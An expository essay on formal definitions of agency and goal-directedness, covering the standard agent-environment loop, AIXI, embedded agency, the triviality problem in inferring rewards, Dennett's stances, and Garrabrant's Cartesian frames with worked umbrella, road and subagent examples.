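# Formal definitions of agency and goal-directedness

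## What a formal definition of an agent has to do

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal. Almost everyone would call a mouse looking for food an agent, but not a falling stone, and people disagree about thermostats, bacteria and computer programs. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is close to how biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word. A formal definition replaces "steer" and "goal" with mathematics, so that two people who examine the same system can calculate whether it is an agent, or how much of one. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a practical reason to want this. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) argues that an AI agent's safety depends on its goals and beliefs, and looks to mathematics for definitions precise enough to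 measure both.

### The standard picture

Most of the mathematics starts from a loop. At each time step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and then takes an action, which may change the environment and with it the next observation. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects it or that it affects. A utility function scores the result. For a mouse at the fork of a maze with cheese at the end of one arm, the smell is the observation, the mouse's turn is the action, and the score is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

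A *policy* π gives the probability of each action for each history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For a mouse that turns toward the smell nine times in ten, π(left | smell on the left) = 0.9. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better satisfy the goal, such as 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. Many authors define it as the sum of the *rewards* at each step. A policy is *optimal* for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

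Levine justifies representing goals as numbers in the usual way, with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences contain no cycles, they do not flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never reverses its preference between them. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does, and only the function's scale and zero point are arbitrary.

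Two models of the environment are common. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent sees the full state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An example is a mouse that can see the whole maze, including the cheese. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the state is hidden and the agent's observations are noisy evidence about it, as when the mouse can smell the cheese but not see it. Such an agent needs a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states. If the smell comes from the correct side four times in five and the mouse starts out considering left and right equally likely, smelling cheese from the left once raises its belief in "left" to 0.8. By Bayes's rule, a second, independent smell from the left raises that to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

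Some definitions also depend on what would happen if someone tampered with the system, which cannot be determined from probabilities alone. A *causal model* is a graph of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has its own mechanism, a rule that fixes its probabilities given its direct causes. An *intervention* replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not necessarily do so.

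The remaining tools are for judging hypotheses about behaviour. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A mouse that turns at random has an entropy of 1 bit per turn, one that follows the smell nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one that always follows it has none. The *log-likelihood* of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the mouse follows the smell ten times out of ten, the nine-in-ten hypothesis scores about −1.5 bits and the random-turning hypothesis scores −10, so the observed turns are about 357 times more probable under the nine-in-ten hypothesis. A *simplicity prior* weights hypotheses before any evidence is considered, typically by 2^−ℓ for a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down in some chosen programming language. A 10-bit rule therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

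Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines nearly all of these elements. As *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ, and keeps those that agree with the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. No computer could run AIXI, but under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate.

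### The boundary and the actions

AIXI is a theory of how an ideal agent would act. It is of little use for deciding whether an unfamiliar machine or organism is an agent, because it takes the agent's boundary, possible actions and goal as given. Work on distinguishing agents from other things makes some of the same assumptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), for example, starts from "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs.

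Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what is wrong with the boundary. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts, so she can reason about and alter herself. The complication that matters most for a definition is that she has no well-defined input and output channels. Suppose the world contains two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Whatever one decides, the other decides too, so Emmy's action is the movement of one robot or of both, depending on where she draws the line around herself.

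Demski and Garrabrant call agents of Alexei's kind "dualistic", and AIXI is the purest case. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI's dualism as a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The environment can overwrite a mouse's policy, for example when a cat kills the mouse.

Like an agent's boundary, its actions are hard to formalize. Choosing means comparing the consequences of different actions, but a physical system takes only one of them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and that knows its own workings well enough to be certain it will take the ten. To find the expected value of taking the five, it must condition on an event of probability zero, and the formula P(B | A) = P(B and A)/P(A) becomes 0/0. The standard calculation is therefore undefined for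 the alternative that the agent must compare with taking the ten. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* examines the most direct repair, letting the agent predict its own actions by the same method as its observations, and reports that useful guarantees about the action sequence are hard to find.

A definition of agency must therefore either accept a boundary from whoever applies it or include a rule for finding one. Workable boundaries can be drawn, and engineers draw them all the time.

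### The triviality problem

The goal raises a worse difficulty, because every system has one unless the definition adds further conditions. The maze shows this. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the smell is always accurate. The mouse then has four deterministic policies. For each policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 when the mouse does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected utility of every policy under each of these functions, and under a fifth that is always 0.

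| Policy | Pays for following the smell | Pays for turning left | Pays for turning right | Pays for avoiding the smell | Never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn left | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Always turn right | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Avoid the smell | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Each policy has a column in which it scores 1 and every other policy scores less. A mouse that runs away from cheese is therefore optimal for some reward function, and so is one that always turns left. The construction works for any deterministic policy in any environment. If the reward is 1 at every step where the output matches the one the policy prescribes, the policy collects N over N steps, which is the maximum. In the last column every policy scores zero, so all four are optimal there too, as is any randomized policy.

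In the first column, a reward for following the smell gives exactly the same numbers as a reward for cheese. So in a maze this small, no calculation based on behaviour can distinguish a natural goal from a contrived one.

The problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally. Many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, which Ng and Russell (2000) called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As a rule of thumb, they picked a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The extreme case is the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent with zero reward may therefore behave in any way, including exactly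 like an agent that wants something, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise zero-reward agents would have to misjudge some agents that do want something.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. They resolve this for agents that also gain from keeping their choices random, provided that an observer sees the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. Their result assumes the observer already knows that there is a reward of a certain kind to find. It does not rule out the utility function that rewards a policy for its own outputs, because the policy maximises that function in any environment. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not rule it out either, because even an agent that is indifferent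 between all lotteries satisfies all the theorem's conditions.

So a definition needs a way to handle the set of possible goals. It can restrict them, as Orseau and colleagues do in their experiments, where the only possible goals are four coloured balloons in a grid. It can penalise them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a definition by Kosoy that weights a utility function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Or it can compare them with a baseline, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does by measuring how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy.

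These remedies exclude different trivial cases. Comparison with chance rules out the zero reward, which favours no action and so predicts nothing. It doesn't rule out a utility function that rewards a policy for its own outputs, because that function predicts the policy perfectly. A penalty on length counts against such a function when the policy is complicated, since the function has to contain the whole policy, but it does nothing against the zero reward, which is about as short as a program can be. To exclude both, a definition needs the comparison and the penalty together, or a restriction that someone chooses by hand.

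### Dennett's stances

Much of the formal work compares ways of predicting a system by how well they work, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

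Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and compare the physical and intentional stances using Dennett's own examples. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" is consistent with any path there, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance works better for a game-playing computer. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is mechanically a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but the short sentence "it wants to win at Go" predicts a good deal of its play.

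The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that explaining behavior by a goal is justified only if the goal unites movements that physiology cannot group together. He calls this the "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. For example, an animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Those movements share the goal of getting food, but they have no physiological feature in common that is not also found in other kinds of movement. An ordinary thermostat looks weak on this test because it has only one trigger and one response, which leaves little for a goal to unite.

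Beliefs complicate the comparison. A mouse that avoids the smell of cheese may dislike cheese, or may want it and believe that the smell is misleading. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) accepts that beliefs and desires can only be ascribed together, and uses three things to constrain both: the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Fewer of these constraints apply to a machine with no evolutionary past.

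Dennett also came close to holding two views of what the success of a stance establishes. In the 1971 paper, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and the choice of stance is pragmatic. For example, a chess computer's opponent does well to take the intentional stance, while its repairman does well to take the physical stance. Ten years later, Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only a person who adopts the intentional stance can discern.

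### Four points of difference

Dennett left the comparison informal. The definitions that make it exact or replace it differ first in what they assume, which matters because a definition can't be used to discover what it already assumes. Nearly all of them assume a boundary or a list of variables, and some also assume a particular utility function.

Formal definitions of agency also differ in the evidence they use. The least demanding use only a record of what a system did. Others use its full policy, which includes what it would do after histories that never occurred. Experiments on the system's surroundings can reveal still more. Levine suggests wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then keeps signaling for heat and drives the temperature further down, which no record of its normal operation would have shown. Other definitions use how the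 system's internal states change.

Some definitions classify a system as either an agent or not, while others assign it a number. A number fits Levine's view that agency comes in degrees, increasing from thermostats to chess engines to humans, but not every such number measures a degree of agency. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent, so a value of 0.9 for the mouse is the probability that it is an agent, not its degree of agency.

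Finally, whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the observer, the choice of variables, or a stated goal. *First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023) classifies definitions by this kind of dependence. Definitions based on prediction put agency "in the eye of the beholder", causal definitions make it a property of the system itself, and relational definitions locate it in how the system relates to other systems. Baltieri doubts that causal definitions are really independent of the observer, since somebody has to choose the variables. Abel and colleagues go further, holding that every verdict about agency depends on prior commitments of this sort.

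## Cartesian frames and the options of an agent

One way to avoid contrived goals is to define an agent without mentioning goals. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats as an agent anything that someone models as choosing freely among options, and examines what those options allow it to bring about. Garrabrant and Demski had already argued that an agent embedded in its world has no well-defined input and output channels, so the theory starts from the agent's options and derives from them what the agent can affect and what it can take into account.

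Decision theorists also start from a set of options, but mostly study which is best. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies the set itself. The paper notes that its idea of an option fits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act, a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

### Drawing a frame

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A world here is a description of how things turn out, in as much or as little detail as the modeller wants, and it can cover a whole history. A *Cartesian frame* over W is a triple

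C = (A, E, ·), with · : A × E → W.

A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environments, and a · e is the world that results when the agent takes option a in environment e. A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell.

Garrabrant's main example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The options are u (umbrella) and n (no umbrella), and the environments are r (rain) and s (sun). That makes four worlds, ur, us, nr and ns, where nr is the world in which it rains and the person has no umbrella. If the person has to decide without knowing the weather, the frame is C₁:

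| C₁ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

If the person looks out of the window first, there are two more options. One is to carry the umbrella if and only if it rains (u↔r), and the other is to carry it if and only if it is sunny (u↔s):

| C₂ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

Looking out of the window is not an event anywhere in C₂. The only trace of it is the two extra rows.

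The rows of C₂ are policies with the same structure as the mouse's four policies in the maze, where following the smell corresponds to u↔r. Garrabrant avoids calling them actions and describes them as ways the agent can choose to be. The matrix is the same whichever pair of policies we treat as basic. We can start with u and n and build the other two from them, or start with "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and define u as the policy that matches in rain and mismatches in sun.

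### What the agent can control

A property of the world is a subset S of W, namely the worlds that have the property. "The person has an umbrella" is {ur, us}, and "it rains" is {ur, nr}. Garrabrant defines three collections of such sets:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∈ S for every e ∈ E}
- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∉ S for every e ∈ E}
- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

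The agent can ensure S if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. S is *controllable* if the agent can do both.

In C₁, row u lies inside {ur, us} and row n lies outside it, so the person controls whether they have an umbrella. They also control the complement, {nr, ns}, but no other set. The umbrella matches the weather in the worlds {ur, ns}. Each row of C₁ has one entry in that set and one outside it, so the person can neither ensure a match nor prevent one. In C₂, row u↔r lies entirely inside the set and row u↔s lies entirely outside it, so the person can control whether the umbrella matches the weather.

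A row that lies inside a set also lies inside every set containing that one, so an agent that can ensure S can ensure whatever follows logically from S. This helps because a theory with output channels has to settle whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. In a frame, the speaker can ensure both, and Garrabrant hopes that this makes the theory less sensitive to where the channel lies.

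### What the agent can observe

Garrabrant defines observation by the conditional policies that an agent has available. Take a set S and two options a₀ and a₁. Let if(S, a₀, a₁) be the set of all options a such that, for every e ∈ E,

- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e, and
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

An option of this kind amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". The set S is *observable* if the agent has such an option for every pair:

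Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a₀, a₁ ∈ A, if(S, a₀, a₁) is not empty}.

To check whether rain is observable in C₂, let S = {ur, nr} and start with a₀ = u and a₁ = n. This pair requires a row with ur in the rain column and ns in the sun column, which is u↔r. Every other pair also requires a row that takes its rain entry from one option and its sun entry from another. Only four such combinations exist, and C₂ contains all of them, so rain is observable in C₂. Rain is not observable in C₁, because C₁ has no row with ur and ns.

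Four worlds have sixteen subsets, which fall into the following groups.

| Sets of worlds | In C₁ | In C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| {ur, us} and {nr, ns}: umbrella, no umbrella | controllable | controllable |
| {ur, ns} and {nr, us}: umbrella matches the weather, or does not | none of these | controllable |
| {ur, nr} and {us, ns}: rain, sun | none of these | observable |
| The four single worlds | preventable only | preventable only |
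| The four sets of three worlds | ensurable only | ensurable only |
| W | ensurable and observable | ensurable and observable |
| The empty set | preventable and observable | preventable and observable |

If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe "not S", "S and T" and "S or T", so the observables include both the agent's evidence and everything it could infer from that evidence. However, the intersection of two controllable sets may not be controllable. In C₂ the person controls {ur, us} and {ur, ns}, but the only world in both sets is ur, which the person cannot ensure because they cannot make it rain.

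### Why no set is both

No set in the table is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant proves that the same is true of every frame with at least one environment:

if E is not empty, then Ctrl(C) ∩ Obs(C) = ∅.

The proof rests on a lemma, stated in Garrabrant's talk slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), that if S is observable, every column lies entirely in S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e were mixed, with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside. Observability would require an option a that copies a₀ when S is true and a₁ when S is false. If a · e were in S, it would have to equal a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e were not in S, it would have to equal a₁ · e, which is in S. So no such option is possible. In the umbrella example, the person would have to carry an umbrella exactly when not carrying one.

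If a set is controllable, one row lies entirely inside it and another entirely outside, so every column has entries both inside and outside the set. A single column is therefore enough for the contradiction.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) narrows the theorem's exception to frames with at least one option and no environments. In such a frame, any claim about every environment is vacuously true, so every set is ensurable, preventable and observable. The empty set and W need no separate exceptions, because in a frame with an environment no agent can ensure the empty set or prevent W. In a one-sided version of the result, if an agent can both ensure and observe S, then S contains every world in the matrix, so S holds whatever the agent does and whatever the environment is.

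People can still watch what they are doing. If worlds are histories, "the room is cold at noon" and "the room is warm at one o'clock" are different sets of worlds, and a person can observe the first and control the second. Garrabrant reads the theorem as a hint that what an agent observes comes earlier in time than what it controls.

### Duplicate rows and columns

Suppose a modeller splits u into carrying the umbrella in the left hand and carrying it in the right, and splits r into light and heavy rain, but keeps the same four worlds.

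| | light rain | heavy rain | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| left hand | ur | ur | us |
| right hand | ur | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | nr | ns |

The matrix is larger than C₁, but the person can't bring about anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count two rows with the same entries as the same act. Formally, a₀ ∼ a₁ if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e ∈ E, and e₀ ∼ e₁ if a · e₀ = a · e₁ for every a ∈ A. Merging duplicate rows and columns gives the *biextensional collapse* of the frame, written Ĉ. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same matrix apart from the names and order of the rows and columns. The frame above collapses to C₁.

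Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames have the same controllable and observable sets. An agent with a thousand ways of doing one thing therefore has no more power than an agent with one way. But whether two options count as the same depends on what the worlds include. If they included which hand held the umbrella, the first two rows would differ, and the person would also control which hand held it.

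### Swapping agent and environment

The *dual* of a frame swaps the two sides:

C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e.

This transposes the matrix, so that columns become rows. In the dual of C₁, the weather is the agent, its options are rain and sun, and it controls {ur, nr}. The person is part of the environment. Taking the dual again restores the original frame.

Two extreme frames show what the swap does to power and information. In the first, a bystander has a single option, and the environment settles which of the four worlds comes about:

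| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch | ur | nr | us | ns |

The bystander controls none of the sixteen subsets but observes all of them, because with only one option every conditional policy reduces to "if S, watch; otherwise, watch". The dual has one column and four rows, and the agent picks the world. It controls fourteen of the sixteen subsets and observes only the empty set and W. Garrabrant concedes that it sounds odd to describe a powerless agent as seeing everything and an all-powerful one as seeing nothing. He answers that, in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on.

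Suppose that S is observable and that the matrix has worlds both inside and outside S. By the lemma, some column lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside. Those columns are rows of the dual C*, so the environment controls S. In C₂, for example, the person observes whether it rains, and the weather controls it. But the environment can control S even when the agent can't observe it. The weather also controls rain in C₁, where the person lacks the options needed to respond to it. If the agent can ensure S, the environment cannot prevent it, because a row entirely inside S and a column entirely outside S would share a cell.

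Nothing in the definition marks A rather than E as the real agent. The calculations are the same whether a modeller reads the columns as the environment's choices or as the person's uncertainty about the situation. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, applied the theory to the atmosphere in his summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both trapping and melting happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. It controls none of the properties definable from hot, neutral and cool. Shah agrees that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, but every definition still applies to it. He picked an unnatural example so that readers would think about the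 underlying rule.

### Goals and probabilities

A frame is compatible with any goal. If a utility function assigns a number to each world, replacing the worlds with their numbers gives an ordinary decision matrix. Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of frame for a driver choosing between two roads:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

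Which road is better depends on how likely each kind of weather is. If all three kinds are equally likely, the seaside road has an expected utility of about 4.3 and the highway is better. If rain is impossible and cloud and sun are equally likely, the seaside road has an expected utility of 6 and is the better choice. A frame does not include these probabilities. Garrabrant says that the theory concerns what an agent could do, not what it does or ought to do, and that utility functions might be added to it later.

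The theory therefore has no triviality problem, because it doesn't address the question that causes it. A person who always takes an umbrella in the rain and one who never does have the same frame, C₂, as long as both could have done otherwise. Any definition that distinguishes them must include more than their options.

The lack of probabilities also affects control. Garrabrant adds to C₂ a third environment in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so the new column contains the same world, m, in every row. Every ensurable set must then contain m, and no preventable set can. No set is both ensurable and preventable, so the person controls nothing, however unlikely the meteor is. The person also counts as observing the meteor, even though it strikes before they are born, because their choice makes no difference in that column and so every conditional policy is available by default.

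Garrabrant suggests two ways to deal with the loss of control. One is to treat the ensurable sets as the agent's outputs, because the person can still ensure {ur, us, m}, "an umbrella, unless there is a meteor". The other is to analyse the frame on the assumption that no meteor strikes, which removes the meteor column. The second gives the more natural answer, but the modeller must decide which possibilities are remote enough to ignore, a decision that would normally be based on probability.

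Observation has a similar weakness because, as Shah points out, a single missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable. The earlier mouse, whose sense of smell is right four times in five, could face an environment where the cheese is on the left but the smell comes from the right. In that environment the mouse can't make its turn depend on where the cheese is, so the cheese's location is not observable. It would still be unobservable if the mouse's sense of smell were right 999 times in 1,000. Unlike beliefs, a frame can't represent the difference between weak and strong evidence.

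### The assumption of choice

The main philosophical objection to the theory is that it assumes what a definition of agency ought to explain. Shah observes that it takes choice as fundamental and so cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. A full description of a deterministic universe contains only one history. As a frame, it would have one row and one column, and its "agent" would observe everything and control nothing. Adding rows requires specifying what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant raised this difficulty with the agent that knows it will take the ten-dollar bill. The frame does not resolve it, because those hypothetical outcomes must already be specified to define the function ·.

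Shah thinks a frame describes agency "from the inside", as it appears to someone making a decision. If you are already modelling part of the world as able to choose, a frame is a good way to represent its point of view. But he warns readers not to expect a method for finding the agents in a neural network.

Garrabrant accepts that free choice is the theory's most basic building block, but argues that a frame is only a way of describing the world. AIXI's boundary is part of that theory's picture of reality, whereas a modeller can put many frames on the same set of worlds, none of which is the true one. Garrabrant suggests imagining the world as an enormous static object. In some parts of it, the state of one thing can be calculated from the state of another regardless of the rest of the world, so those parts look like functions. "Whichever option I pick, a definite result follows" is one such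 pattern, and whether it appears may depend on how we divide up the world.

Garrabrant also thinks the assumption is worth making because it replaces several others. The standard loop assumes actions, observations and time, and he wants to derive all of them from the matrix, along with agents that are parts of other agents. He compares this with Judea Pearl's work on causality, which infers causal diagrams from probabilities, and with a problem in game theory. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split 12 units either 6–6 or 9–3, and the other accepts or rejects. A tree diagram shows that the offer comes first and that the second player sees it. The bare table of strategies has four rows for the second player, one for each way of answering the two offers, but doesn't show who moves first. Garrabrant asks when the tree can be recovered from such a table. Part of this structure can be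 recovered from C₂. It has no labels for time or information, but its four rows show that the choice of umbrella can depend on the weather.

This defence works well against the complaint that the theory assumes some mysterious freedom from physics, but it does not help much in deciding what is an agent. Suppose a frame has a single environment and gives a stone the options "fall" and "float". In that frame, the stone controls whether it falls. We know from physics that "float" is absurd, but nothing in the definition of a frame excludes it.

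Shah liked the theory despite these limits. People working on AI safety had long discussed where to draw the boundary around an agent, and he thought frames gave them the first good formal way to compare different boundaries.

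## Subagents, levels of description and time in Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a decision matrix with worlds in its cells. The theory adds rules for comparing these matrices and for turning one into another. Garrabrant and colleagues hope to use these rules to describe the same decision at different levels of detail, and to say exactly how the options of a company, its sales department and a person in that department are related.

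### Maps between frames

The basic comparison is a *morphism*. Take two frames over the same worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions

g : A → B and h : F → E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a ∈ A and f ∈ F.

The function g translates each option in C into an option in D, and the function h translates each environment in D into an environment in C. The equation requires that an option in C and an environment in D give the same world whichever of the two is translated.

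In the paper's example, the driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway discovers a country road. It is as fast as the highway and has a good view in any weather, so she values it at 6.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from her old frame to this one that sends each old road and each kind of weather to itself. For the seaside road under cloud, for instance, both sides of the equation equal 5. There is no morphism from the new frame to the old one, because it would have to match the country road with a road that gives 6, and neither old road ever gives 6.

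The backward direction of h matters when the two frames have different environments. Suppose the new frame divides rain into light and heavy, and the old roads give the same results in both. Then h sends both to "rain", so every old option has a definite result in every new environment. A forward map could send "rain" to light rain and leave heavy rain without a counterpart.

If there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, the agent of D can ensure everything the agent of C can. When row a lies inside a set S, so does row g(a), because each entry g(a) ⋆ f of row g(a) equals the entry a · h(f) of row a. The same argument works for preventing, and therefore for controlling. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the ninth post in Garrabrant's series on frames, treats a morphism as an interface through which the agent of C acts in the environment of D.

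### Coarse and fine descriptions

A morphism compares frames over the same worlds, but modellers also disagree about how much detail a world should include. Let p be a function that sends each world in a detailed set W to a world in a less detailed set V. Applying p to every cell of a frame over W gives a frame over V:

p°(A, E, ·) = (A, E, ⋆), where a ⋆ e = p(a · e).

The options and environments stay the same. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with someone choosing a snack, who may or may not ask for chocolate:

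| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

If the person enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, p replaces each snack with its number. The first two columns become duplicates, and so do the last two. After merging them, only the difference that matters to the decision is left:

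| | only fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Here the simplification is harmless because it keeps everything the person cares about. The statistician Leonard Savage asked what guarantees this in general, since the best act in a simple description might not be best in a more detailed one. The map p° makes his question precise but does not provide an answer.

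An agent's powers can also change with the level of description. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in the series, considers properties that both a detailed and a coarse description can express. The agent controls such a property at one level exactly when it controls it at the other. If the agent observes the property in the detailed frame, it also observes it in the coarse one, but it may observe it only in the coarse one.

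In the post's example, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. Working out the answer makes the AI hot, and so does wasting energy on purpose. Each world specifies whether the number was prime, whether the answer was right and whether the AI got hot.

| Strategy | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| work it out, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
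| say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If we ignore heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime. If we include heat, it can't, because observability would require a strategy that has the same results as "say 'prime' without thinking" when the number is prime and "say 'not prime' without thinking" when it isn't. No strategy has the required row, which is "right, cool" in both columns.

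So in this theory, an agent observes a fact only if it can act on the fact without leaving any other trace in the world as described. This makes frames awkward to apply to the inside of a machine, because acting on information normally changes something inside the agent. If the description is detailed enough to include those changes, the agent may observe very little.

### Members and commitments

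A member of a team doesn't choose the team's action alone, but helps to choose it. Garrabrant's definition of a *subagent* therefore treats the choice within the team as a frame of its own. Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be the team's frame. Let Z = (A, X, ⋄) be a frame in which A contains the member's options, X contains the possible choices of everyone else on the team, and the "worlds" are the team's options, B. Putting the two together gives the member's frame on the world outside:

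D°(Z) = (A, X × F, •), where a • (x, f) = (a ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

The member's choice a and the teammates' choice x together determine the team's option, a ⋄ x. That option and the outside environment f determine the outcome. A frame C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if there is a Z for which C and D°(Z) are the same after merging duplicate rows and columns in each.

Suppose two guards, Ann and Ben, each have an alarm button, and the alarm sounds if either presses. As a team they simply choose between "alarm" and "quiet". Ann's frame is a two-by-two table:

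| | Ben presses | Ben doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Ann presses | alarm | alarm |
| Ann doesn't press | alarm | quiet |

The team controls whether the alarm sounds. Ann can make it sound but can't keep it silent, so she does not control it, and neither does Ben. Each guard is a *multiplicative* subagent of the team, meaning that every option of the team appears somewhere in Z. The subagents are called multiplicative because of how their choices combine, with each pair of choices determining what the team does.

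The members' frames don't determine the team's frame. If a caretaker has a third button, Ann's and Ben's tables each stay the same after merging duplicates, but Ann and Ben together can no longer guarantee quiet.

An *additive* subagent is an agent that has given up some options, and adding them back restores the original agent. In this case Z has only one environment, so nobody else helps make the choice. If the person with the umbrella promises to decide before looking out of the window, the four-row frame C₂ shrinks to the two-by-two frame C₁, with only "umbrella" and "no umbrella" left. They can then no longer observe rain or control whether the umbrella matches the weather. Similarly, a driver who vows never to take the country road returns to her two-road frame.

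As *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* puts it, additive subagents have fewer options and multiplicative ones have "less refined options". Any subagent relation can be split into one of each:

C is a subagent of D (written C ◁ D) exactly when there is a frame M such that C is a multiplicative subagent of M and M is an additive subagent of D.

In the post's example, a group of children is deciding whether to play baseball or football. When they choose football, the group makes a commitment, and Alice the football player is a member of the resulting team. According to the post, this split between commitment and membership may look less natural in other cases.

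"Subagent" suggests a part of something larger, but the relation can hold in both directions between different frames. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob:

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | cake | cake |
| Alice picks pie | pie | pie |
| Alice leaves it to Bob | cake | pie |

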